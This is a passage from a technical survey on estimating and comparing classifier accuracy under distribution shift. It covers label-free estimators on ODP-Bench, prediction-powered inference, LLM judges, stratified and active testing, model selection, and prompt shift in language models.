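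A method can rank models perfectly and still give bad estimates. If three models have target accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a method estimates 85%, 90% and 95%, ρ is 1, although the estimates are 20 points too high on average. Small errors can also reverse the ranking of models with similar accuracies. If the target accuracies are 70%, 70.5% and 71%, and the estimates are 71%, 70.5% and 70%, ρ is −1, although no estimate is off by more than a point.

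In real results too, a method can rank models well but estimate their accuracy poorly. On CIFAR-100 with corruptions, average thresholded confidence (ATC) has a ρ of 0.948 in ODP-Bench. When Li and colleagues applied it to the same kind of data with other networks, its accuracy estimates were off by 19.5 points on average. On the FMoW satellite images, ATC and thresholded optimal transport (COTT) rank models about equally well, with ρ values of 0.964 and 0.955, but Li and colleagues found average errors of 2.6 points for ATC and 8.8 for COTT. A high ρ may be enough for choosing between models, but a hospital deciding whether its only model is good enough needs a close estimate of that model's accuracy.

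ρ can be misleading even for choosing a model, because it gives mistakes at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as those at the top. On one split of NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings, ATC had a ρ of 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest.

### Results by kind of shift

The table gives ρ for ATC, difference of confidences (DoC), agreement on the line and confidence optimal transport (COT). The last column shows how many of the ten methods have a ρ above 0.7, the threshold ODP-Bench uses to call a method effective.

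| Dataset | Shift | ATC | DoC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.357 | 5 |
| RxRx1 | New batches of cell images | 0.983 | −0.738 | 0.979 | 0.885 | 6 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 0 |
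| Camelyon17 | A new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.796 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | −0.960 | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst group only | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | −0.922 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group only | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.786 | 1 |

Agreement is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Plain COT manages seven and DoC five.

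The team conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but their results support only a weaker version of this claim. Nine methods are effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only four are effective on ImageNet-C and two on TinyImageNet-C, a smaller version of it. The team used only the most severe corruptions for both ImageNet sets. Nine methods are also effective on NICO++, even though its shifts are natural. The team suggest that these methods work on NICO++ because changing the background alters the inputs much more than the relation between inputs and labels, so the shift is mostly covariate shift.

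Other natural shifts are much harder. Five methods are effective on PACS and OfficeHome, which have four styles of image each, but only two are effective on DomainNet, which has six. None is effective on either camera-trap dataset, and on Terra Incognita no method's ρ reaches 0.5. Most of the papers that introduced these methods focus on variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, so an ecologist who had read only those papers would expect the methods to work far better on images from a new camera than they do.

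The DoC column probably understates how well that method performs. ODP-Bench describes its version as the difference between average confidence on the target and on the source, without source accuracy. By that score, a model with 95% source accuracy whose confidence falls by 10 points ranks below one with 70% source accuracy whose confidence falls by 5 points. Including source accuracy reverses the ranking, with estimates of 85% and 65%. Deng and colleagues, who include source accuracy, found a ρ of 0.953 for DoC on ImageNet-R, compared with 0.338 in ODP-Bench. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

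Source accuracy may explain much of the best methods' success too. ATC uses it to set its threshold, and agreement on the line uses it to estimate each model's target accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy lie almost exactly on a line for ImageNet-V2, so ranking the models by source accuracy alone should give a ρ close to 1 without any target inputs. ODP-Bench doesn't include this baseline among its ten methods, so ATC's ρ of 0.993 on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence that the unlabelled images helped.

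Results also depend on which models are tested. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm has a ρ of 0.260 across the 109 networks in ODP-Bench, whereas Deng and colleagues found a ρ of 0.94 with a larger and more varied collection that included vision-language models.

### An estimator that runs backwards

The ODP-Bench results table also gives an average over the ten methods for each dataset, but these averages are misleading. One of the methods is meta-distribution energy, which Peng, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024). They assign each input an "energy", −T ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where z are the logits and T is a temperature, so higher logits give lower energy. As fog on CIFAR-10 images got thicker, accuracy fell and average energy rose. Their score rescales the energies across a dataset. They argue that it follows the model's loss, so a high score should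 go with low accuracy.

Peng and colleagues turn the score into an accuracy estimate by fitting a line to labelled corrupted data, which accounts for whether the score rises or falls with accuracy. ODP-Bench uses the raw score, and its ρ is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. Reversing the score's sign raises the average ρ for CIFAR-10-C from 0.746 to 0.912 and lowers the one for CheXpert from −0.248 to −0.355. The gap between easy and hard datasets is therefore larger than in the published averages.

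COT's negative values need a different explanation. It has a ρ of 0.980 on CIFAR-10-C, so its score normally ranks models in the right order, but on Waterbirds it actually ranks them in nearly reverse order.

### Why optimal transport reverses the ranking

For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the target is a single group on which models do badly: waterbirds on land, blond men and ill women, respectively. Every input in the target therefore has the same label. Lu and colleagues designed COT assuming that the mix of labels stays close to the source mix, and ODP-Bench suggests that this is why COT fails on these three datasets.

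COT can rank models in the reverse order of their accuracy. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, but all of the target images do. Suppose one model recognises 40% of the target birds as waterbirds and another recognises 80%, and both are completely confident in every answer. COT has to assign the label "waterbird" to only 23% of the images, so it counts 17% of the first model's answers and 57% of the second's as mistakes. It therefore estimates their accuracies as 83% and 43%. Once a model recognises more than 23% of the birds, its estimated accuracy falls as its true accuracy rises.

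This is a failure under label shift, and it would happen even if no model had learned a spurious correlation.

### Confident mistakes on the worst group

ATC doesn't assume anything about the mix of labels, yet its ρ is only 0.219 on Waterbirds, 0.392 on CelebA and 0.052 on CheXpert. Each value comes from 30 models. With that many, chance alone fairly often produces values between about −0.36 and 0.36, so ATC may give almost no information about the models' order.

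The ODP-Bench team suspect overconfidence. A model trained on CelebA learns that blond hair goes with women, so it can be very sure that a blond man is not blond. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found direct evidence for this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They studied models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold, using five datasets with known spurious correlations. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but it lowered accuracy on CelebA's worst group because the model was more likely to be wrong there when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, online comments and a version of CheXpert, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

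The fifth dataset, MultiNLI, was less extreme. When the model answered only the half of the sentence pairs it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. High confidence can become a sign of error when a model is wrong more often than right. Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is then right on 69% of the group, and on 82% of the examples where its confidence is at least 1. If the curve is centred at −0.5 instead, the model is right on 31% of the group and 18% of the confident examples.

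Agreement can mislead for a similar reason. If two models each classify a share a of a group correctly, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of it, assuming two classes and independent errors. This is 68% whether a is 80% or 20%. When accuracy is below 50%, agreement rises as accuracy falls. Models that share a shortcut don't err independently, so they may agree even more often on wrong answers.

A few methods did well on one of the three datasets. DoC has a ρ of 0.825 on Waterbirds, and a method that measures how well the predicted classes separate in the model's features has a ρ of 0.782 on CheXpert. But DoC's ρ on CheXpert is −0.752, and nobody could have known which method to trust on which dataset without target labels.

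### The PACS control

A target set in which every input has the same label could be enough to cause these failures, even if the model doesn't rely on a spurious correlation. To test this, ODP-Bench split PACS into its seven categories and ranked the models on each, using five methods that don't need a variety of labels, including ATC, DoC and agreement.

The failure did not appear. In every category, ρ was between 0.737 and 0.878 for ATC, between 0.671 and 0.829 for DoC, and between 0.677 and 0.916 for agreement. The team concludes that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures on the other three datasets.

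That is a reasonable conclusion for the methods they tested, though PACS also has more classes and a different kind of shift. A stricter control would be to train models on a version of Waterbirds without the link between bird and background, then test them on the same waterbirds on land. The PACS test left out COT and COTT, whose failures could come from the change in label mix alone.

### Where the ATC theorem stops applying

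These results suggest that real networks don't meet the conditions of Garg and colleagues' theorem, under which ATC estimates are correct however often a spurious correlation holds in the target. If they did, ATC would correctly estimate every model's accuracy on waterbirds on land, and its ρ would be close to 1.

The proof relies on two properties of the toy model. The classifier makes no mistakes on inputs where the correlation holds, and each mistake it makes on other inputs is less confident than any of its answers on those where it holds. The mistakes are less confident because the shortcut always has the same strength, so when it points the wrong way, the reliable feature counteracts it and lowers the score.

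Real networks probably break both conditions. They make ordinary mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures even when the background matches the bird. The background also varies in strength, so a waterbird in an obvious forest can get a more confident answer than a landbird in front of a few vague branches. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups contain disproportionately many confident mistakes, which cannot happen in the toy model.

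Suppose the correlation holds in 95% of source examples, where a network is wrong 3% of the time, and fails in the other 5%, where it is wrong 40% of the time. The source error is 4.85%, so ATC sets its threshold so that 4.85% of source scores fall below it, which makes its estimate exactly right on the source. If most mistakes in the second group are confident, perhaps only 10% of that group falls below the threshold. ATC would then estimate an error of 10% on a target containing only the second group, when the true error is 40%. A network that relies more heavily on the background could be more confident as well as less accurate, so ATC can also rank networks incorrectly.

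The theorem also assumes that the two classes are symmetric. This may not hold in Waterbirds, where the target contains only waterbirds on land, and a network may behave quite differently on those than on landbirds on water.

### Architecture, pretraining and severity

The team used PACS to study how the choice of model affects the estimators. For most methods, ρ was lower with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, than with the smaller ResNet-50. ATC was the exception. ATC and COTT ranked models better when the models had been pretrained without labels, and best when they started from CLIP. Agreement did best with ordinary supervised pretraining. The team suggest that pretraining without labels makes models less overconfident, but they didn't test this.

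They also report that estimators do slightly better on models trained with specialised generalisation methods than on ERM models. The average ρ was 0.553 for ERM and between 0.569 and 0.620 for the four alternatives. Reversing the sign of the energy score raises all five averages and puts ERM (0.700) above SWAD (0.695) and CORAL (0.693), though still below RSC (0.738) and Mixup (0.757).

More severe shifts can make ranking harder. The team tested this with neighbourhood invariance, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when an input is slightly altered, and found that its ρ fell as the corruptions in ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C became stronger. But severity alone is a poor predictor of whether a method works. The team describe both NICO++ and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, as strong shifts, yet several methods still work on them.

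Of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench, 27 contain images, and the other two require sorting reviews and comments into a few classes. The models are modest in size, and ODP-Bench left out five ImageNet networks because they didn't fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On the three datasets with the worst results, the target contains only the worst group. A hospital is more likely to see such a group grow from, say, 5% of its patients to 30%, and ODP-Bench did not test how well the estimators rank models on a mixture like that.

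## Adding a small number of labels from the new inputs

A clinic that doesn't know which label-free estimate to trust can diagnose some of the new patients. Even a few target labels provide direct evidence about p_T(y∣x), which unlabelled inputs do not. The data from the undiagnosed patients were consistent with a model error of 23% under covariate shift and 12% under label shift. If the clinic diagnoses 100 randomly chosen patients from this group, it should find that the model made about 23 mistakes in the first case and 12 in the second. Each count typically varies by three or four by chance, so the clinic can usually distinguish the two cases without assuming either kind of shift.

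### What a random sample can measure

If a model is correct on a fraction a of target inputs, its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). With 100 labels and 80% accuracy, that is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. Halving the interval takes 400 labels, and narrowing it to one point either way takes about 6,100.

If a model's accuracy is 80%, an estimate of it from 100 randomly chosen, labelled inputs is off by about 3 percentage points on average, whatever the kind of shift. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) was more accurate on some shifts but far less accurate on others. Labels are therefore most valuable when the kind of shift is unknown.

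Small samples are much less informative about rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%, so finding no failures in 300 labelled inputs gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That bound would be low enough for sorting holiday photographs but perhaps not for detecting tumours.

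Rare groups cause a similar problem. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing a group that makes up 1% of the target. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one member, but a single example provides very little information about accuracy in that group. If someone can recognise the group without labels, for example from the scanner's make, sampling from it separately takes far fewer labels.

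### Prediction-powered inference

A proxy that is easy to compute, such as a second model's verdict on each answer or the model's own confidence, can make each label more informative. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) average the proxy over many unlabelled inputs, then use a small labelled sample to correct that average for the proxy's errors.

To estimate accuracy this way, let z be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be the proxy's prediction of z. With N unlabelled inputs and n labelled ones,

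estimated accuracy = (average of g on the N inputs) + (average of z − g on the n inputs)

variance = Var(z − g)/n + Var(g)/N

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. When N is large, the second term is tiny, so precision depends mainly on how much the proxy's mistakes vary.

Suppose the proxy counts 83% of 10,000 unlabelled answers as right. On 100 labelled inputs, it wrongly accepts five answers and wrongly rejects three, so the correction is −2 points and the estimated accuracy is 81%. The variance of z (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is about 0.16, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points from the 100 labels alone. The variance of z − g, where g is the proxy's verdict on the same scale, is about 0.08, which reduces the standard error to 2.8 points. Getting the same precision from labels alone would take about 200 of them.

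This proxy is correct on 92% of answers, which is hard to achieve. If a yes-or-no proxy produces false positives and false negatives equally often, the variance of z − g equals its error rate. A proxy that is correct 84% of the time would therefore leave the variance at 0.16 and save no labels. One that is correct 70% of the time would raise the standard error to 5.5 points.

A bad proxy widens the confidence interval, but the interval still contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time if the labelled sample is large enough for the normal approximation. This is because the formula subtracts the proxy's average mistake, as measured on the labelled sample.

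This works only if the labelled inputs are a random sample from the target. If the proxy overestimates accuracy by 2 points at the old hospital and by 15 at the new one, correcting it with the old hospital's labels would leave the estimate 13 points too high, and the interval would not reflect that error. The doubly robust estimator of Lin and colleagues has a similar formula but uses source labels, so it also needs importance weights and an assumption about the shift.

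*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the harm from a bad proxy by multiplying g by a number λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. With the best λ and many unlabelled inputs, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the labels-only variance, where ρ is the correlation between z and g. In large samples, a useless proxy should therefore do almost no harm. With few labels, estimating λ adds some noise.

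The method also assumes that the proxy was not trained on the labels used to correct it, since it would look too accurate on them. One solution is to set some labels aside for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the labels into parts and, for each part, train a proxy on the others and measure its mistakes on the part left out. This was consistently more powerful than a single split.

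### Language models as proxy labellers

Language models are convenient proxies because they can judge almost any text, but they are imperfect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models with nine ways of reducing bias. The best combination, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the reference judgements 71.0% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.549).

To estimate roughly how much such a judge helps, suppose people prefer each of two answers half the time, and a judge with balanced mistakes matches them on 71% of pairs. The variance with labels alone is 0.25. A full correction (λ = 1) would raise it to 0.29, which is worse than not using the judge. The best λ would reduce it to about 0.21, so the same precision would need about 18% fewer labels. Soumik's judges date from 2025, and a stronger judge could save more.

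Average agreement can also hide mistakes that depend on the input. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias, such as favouring longer answers, and reports overall bias rates of 10% to 12% for three models from early 2025. A model trained to correct known biases may not handle new ones. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned critic on judges' reactions to fabricated citations, assertive wording and neat formatting, and performance got worse in five of nine cases. Asking the judge to review its own decision improved performance in 20 of 21 cases across seven kinds of bias, but measuring the remaining mistakes would still require target labels.

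Another approach is to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and accepts 76% of all answers on the target. If a is the true accuracy, then 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.76, so a is 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in a more general estimate and warns that evaluations can become biased when a judge performs unevenly across the data. If the judge accepted 40% of wrong answers on the target, it would accept 80% of all answers, and the same equation would give an accuracy of 86% instead of the true 80%. Measuring the two rates on labelled target inputs would avoid this error.

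### Stratified sampling

A proxy can also help decide which inputs to label. Stratified sampling divides the target inputs into groups with similar proxy scores, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. The estimate is

Σ (N_h/N) × (average of z in the sample from stratum h)

where N_h is the size of stratum h. The weights depend on the strata's sizes, so sampling one stratum more heavily doesn't bias the estimate. This works even if the proxy's scores are wrong.

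In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared stratification with prediction-powered correction. They used human preferences between language model answers, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges. In each simulated evaluation, they revealed only a quarter of the human labels and compared the resulting estimates with the average over all the labels.

Dividing each dataset's natural groups into ten strata by judge score, then labelling in proportion to size, reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. Correcting the estimate without these strata reduced it by 5% to 38%. The two methods mostly used the same information, so even the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5% after stratification. On 19 question-answering systems, the additional reduction was at most 5.3%. A team that has already stratified by score may therefore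 gain little from a more complicated estimator.

Labelling more inputs where the model is less confident can also help. Correctness varies little in a stratum with 98% accuracy, so a few labels are enough there. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimate by making the number of labels in each stratum proportional to N_h S_h, where N_h is the stratum's size and S_h is the standard deviation of z within it. S_h is unknown before labelling, so developers often estimate it from the model's or the judge's confidence.

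Suppose a model is confident about half the target inputs and unsure about the other half, on which it is 62% accurate. Its developers expect 98% accuracy on the confident half, so Neyman allocation gives that half 22 of 100 labels. The table shows the standard error if accuracy on the confident half is 98%, as expected, and if it is only 70%.

| Labels (confident half, unsure half) | Confident half 98% accurate | Confident half 70% accurate |
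|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 22, 78 | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |

If the model makes confident mistakes, the small gain becomes a larger loss. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because some labels come from the confident half. If the developers had labelled only the unsure half, no weighting could have revealed the mistakes in the confident half. On CelebA, where models were often confidently wrong about blond men, labelling only the unsure half could miss many of the most important failures.

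Liu and colleagues found that allocating labels by the automatic score's apparent uncertainty can reduce or increase error. For each of the 19 question-answering systems, they used 250 labels to estimate how often the cited evidence supported the system's answers to the same 1,000 questions. This allocation reduced the squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one of the others. In that system's highest-scoring stratum, people judged only 77% of answers to be supported, but the scores were close to certain, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5.

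Using some labels as a pilot can reveal such problems, but if the pilot results determine how many more labels a stratum gets, they also affect their own weight in a simple average. With the best allocation rule that Liu and colleagues learned from a pilot, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size avoids this problem.

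### Active testing

Active testing selects inputs individually rather than by stratum. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how likely each label is for a given input, and the tester is more likely to select inputs where these predictions imply a high loss. This favours inputs where the surrogate is uncertain or its predictions differ from those of the model being tested. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) showed how to remove the bias that this selection introduces.

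Suppose half the inputs look hard and half look easy. The model gets 30% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones wrong, so its true error rate is 16%. If three quarters of the labels go to hard inputs, the unweighted average will be 23% in expectation. Hard inputs were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled as under random sampling, so each hard result should get a weight of 2/3, while easy inputs were half as likely, so each easy result should get a weight of 2. The weighted average is then 0.75 × 30% × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2% × 2 = 16%.

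In practice the tester chooses inputs one at a time and doesn't label any of them twice, so the exact weight changes slightly at each step. For the mth of M labels from a pool of N inputs, it is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the tester chose that input. Random sampling gives q_m = 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. The estimated loss is the average of the M losses multiplied by these weights.

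Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. Even a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Across four text-classification datasets, the squared error of the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

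Confident mistakes are a problem here too. If an input is a twentieth as likely to be picked as it would be under random sampling, its weight is about 20. With 100 labels, one mistake on such an input adds about 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Most runs won't include such a mistake, so their estimates will be too low. The estimate is unbiased over many runs, but a hospital normally does only one.

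Something similar probably caused the main failure that Berrada and colleagues report. Active testing did poorly on movie-review sentences when a 70-billion-parameter model was both the surrogate and the model under test. Many labels in this dataset were wrong, including 75% of those on the 45 examples with the highest loss. The surrogate would have predicted a low loss on these examples, so the few it selected would have had large weights. Either removing the high-loss examples or using the smaller surrogate solved the problem.

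One safeguard is to choose some inputs at random. If the tester does this for 10% of the labels, no weight can be much above 10. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use this safeguard and combine active testing with a proxy. They subtract the part of each loss that the proxy predicts, apply the weights to the remainder, and choose inputs where they expect it to be large. On two image datasets, random sampling did better than ordinary active testing, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. The combined method did better than random sampling in every setting except one, where the two methods were about equal.

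But random sampling is a weak baseline. In the study by Liu and colleagues, RobustASI, a recent active method, beat a version of itself with uniform sampling on 18 of 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling from ten strata on only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controlled only the expected number of labels.

### Choosing between candidate rules

Choosing between two classifiers takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one. When both give the same answer for an input, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that input doesn't help to choose between them. With two classes, the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's is d(2a − 1), where d is the share of inputs on which they disagree and a is how often the first is right on those inputs. All the labels should therefore come from inputs on which the two disagree.

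In the earlier example, the bird rule and the background rule disagree on 20 of the 100 bird pictures. Four random labels would miss all 20 about 40% of the time. A single label from the 20, say for a waterbird on land, would show which rule is right if that rule never makes mistakes. If the better classifier is right on only 80% of the disagreements, 15 such labels would be enough to identify it more than 99% of the time. A random sample would need about 75 labels to include 15 disagreements.

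DivDis and ACE produce candidates that are meant to disagree in this way. Lee and colleagues ranked target inputs by how much the DivDis heads disagreed and labelled the top few. On the images that combine a digit with a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head. When the spurious correlations in the source data were complete, DivDis did better with 4 target labels than two methods that trained on 128. Much of this advantage came from the unlabelled target data that DivDis also trained on.

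Target labels can also show which assumption about a shift fits better. In the clinic example, 12.5% of patients with a cough are healthy under covariate shift and 56% under label shift. If the clinic diagnoses 20 patients who have a cough, it should find two or three healthy ones in the first case and about 11 in the second. If neither assumption is right, the clinic would learn only which one is closer for these patients.

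With many candidates, an adaptive search can help. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, reduced the number of labels needed to find the best classifier by up to 94% compared with the strongest baseline. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, improved on this with a method called CODA:

1. Combine all the models' predictions into a provisional label for each input, and use these labels to estimate each model's accuracy on each class.
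2. Calculate the probability that each model is the best.
3. Label the input that should reduce uncertainty about the best model the most.
4. Update the estimates and repeat from step 2.

CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of 26 tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80%. The researchers also measured the chosen model's total shortfall from the best one over the first 100 labels. By this measure, CODA beat five other methods on 18 tasks but did worse than random sampling on four, including tumour detection at a new hospital. On a grammar task, its total shortfall was six times that of random sampling. It had overestimated how balanced the classes were and chose a model that always gave the same answer. CODA's starting point could also skew its choice if most of the candidates shared a shortcut.

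Labels collected to choose between models are a poor measure of the chosen model's accuracy. They come mostly from inputs where the candidates disagree, and all the candidates could be wrong where they agree. Labelling a separate random sample avoids this problem.

Allocating labels in a way that improves accuracy estimates can make it harder to choose the best model. Liu and colleagues found that, with 250 labels per system, score-based allocation estimated accuracy better than proportional sampling for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. But it identified the best system in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, score-based allocation picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

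### When the target keeps moving

All these intervals apply only to the population from which the labelled inputs were drawn. Stratified sampling and active testing estimate performance on a fixed pool, and prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs share one distribution. If a hospital labels scans in January and changes its scanner in March, the January interval no longer applies. Combining the January labels with new unlabelled scans doesn't restore the guarantee, because the proxy's mistakes may have changed.

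A hospital that keeps labelling a small random sample of scans has to decide how many old labels to include in its accuracy estimate. Suppose it labels 25 scans a month while the model's accuracy falls by one percentage point a month from about 80%. The table shows how far the average accuracy over recent months would be from the current accuracy.

| Months included | Labels | Standard error | Overestimate due to old labels |
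|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8.0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 300 | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |

The usual 95% interval reflects only the standard error. With 12 months of labels, it would extend about 4.5 points either way. This is less than the overestimate, so the interval would usually miss the current accuracy. The best window depends on how quickly accuracy is changing, which is hard to measure with 25 labels a month.

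Choosing a model is also harder when inputs arrive in a stream. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) notes that many earlier streaming methods assumed i.i.d. data. Its method is more likely to request a label when the candidates' predictions suggest that the label would be informative. But if all the candidates begin to make the same new mistake, their predictions will still agree, and a method that relies on disagreement is unlikely to request the labels that would reveal the mistake. Some labels should therefore always come from a random sample.

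## Language models, reward models and monitors on unfamiliar inputs

A random sample of new inputs is useful only if someone can label it, and people may be least able to judge the language model outputs they most want to check. A radiologist can check a tumour detector's answers on 100 scans, but hardly anyone could check 100 programs of 50,000 lines each.

The source distribution is also harder to define. Developers pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, fine-tune it on example conversations and often train it further on ratings of its answers. Outsiders rarely know what the pretraining text contained, so researchers often treat the fine-tuning data as the source. This is workable, but a prompt that is nothing like the fine-tuning data may still resemble a lot of pretraining text.

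Image classifiers pick from a fixed list of labels, so checking whether two of them agree is easy. Agreement between language models is harder to check, because two good answers to a request for a cover letter may not share a single sentence. Researchers usually use another language model to compare such answers, and its mistakes may be correlated with those of the model it is judging.

The behaviour being checked may be honesty or harmlessness instead of accuracy on a task. People can label an answer as honest or dishonest only if they can find out what is true. The labelled data therefore leave out cases that people can't check, even though the behaviour needs to hold there too. Researchers can't measure performance on these cases directly, so they rely on benchmarks with a similar shift between training and test inputs.

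### Shift in user prompts

Language models receive new kinds of input whenever their users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. They kept the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations, then divided them in three ways: into 12 equal periods between April 2023 and May 2024, into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, and into eight user groups, based on when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

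This gave 192 pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers measured the shift without labels, by comparing 1,000 source prompts with 1,000 target prompts. They used four measures:

- MAUVE turns each prompt into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how the two sets of prompts are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means that they are spread identically, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap.
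- The Δ-score is the probability that a random target prompt is at least as typical of the source as a random source prompt. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed and lower if the target prompts are unusual.
- Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Here, the model is one fine-tuned on the source prompts.
- BLEU counts the short sequences of words that the two sets have in common.

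To find out how much the shift mattered, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on source prompts and another, the oracle, on prompts from the target's own period, group or region. Both copies learned from responses written by OpenAI's models. The two copies then answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average results for the source-trained copy.

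| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples, no shift | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| Later period | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a large performance drop, with an average loss of 73%. That figure is the share of comparisons that the source-trained copy lost, not the share of its answers that were bad or a fall in accuracy. A copy could answer every prompt acceptably and still lose most comparisons to a slightly better one. Two equally good copies would each lose some comparisons, so the loss rate has to be compared with the win rate. For later periods, the two rates differ by only seven percentage points.

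The results for time and for user groups are also hard to compare, because the oracles had different advantages over the source-trained copies. An oracle for the seventh period trained on a sample of all the data up to and including that period. If the source-trained copy had data up to the third period, about half of the oracle's examples came from those same periods. The oracles for user groups and regions trained only on data from the target group or region.

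Even so, losing 87% of comparisons and winning 2% is surprisingly lopsided for two copies of one base model that learned from the same kind of responses. Near-duplicate prompts might explain part of it. The researchers removed exact duplicates but noticed that people who sent many prompts often reused templates, so an oracle may have trained on prompts almost the same as the test prompts.

The label-free measures predicted the size of the loss poorly. The shift measured by MAUVE was far larger between regions than between user groups, but the loss rates were almost the same. Perplexity showed no more shift between user groups than between random samples. The measures were more informative within one kind of shift. As the time between training and test data increased, the gap to the oracle and the shift measured by MAUVE both tended to grow. Tokyo and California had an unusually high MAUVE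 of 0.54, and a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California.

Some of the regional shift may come from differences in language. One of the researchers' example prompts from Paris is in French, although they had meant to keep only English. A low MAUVE score would give a company good reason to read some of the new prompts, but the company couldn't tell from the score how much its model's performance had dropped.

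### Lacking an ability or failing to apply it

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use it in place of human raters while training a language model, so it has to score many answers that no person has rated. If it scores them badly, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned to reward something else.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tried to separate these two causes. They built 69 distribution shifts in which a reward model learns from one kind of instruction and then has to choose the better response to another. For each shift, they calculated

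elicitation = S / T

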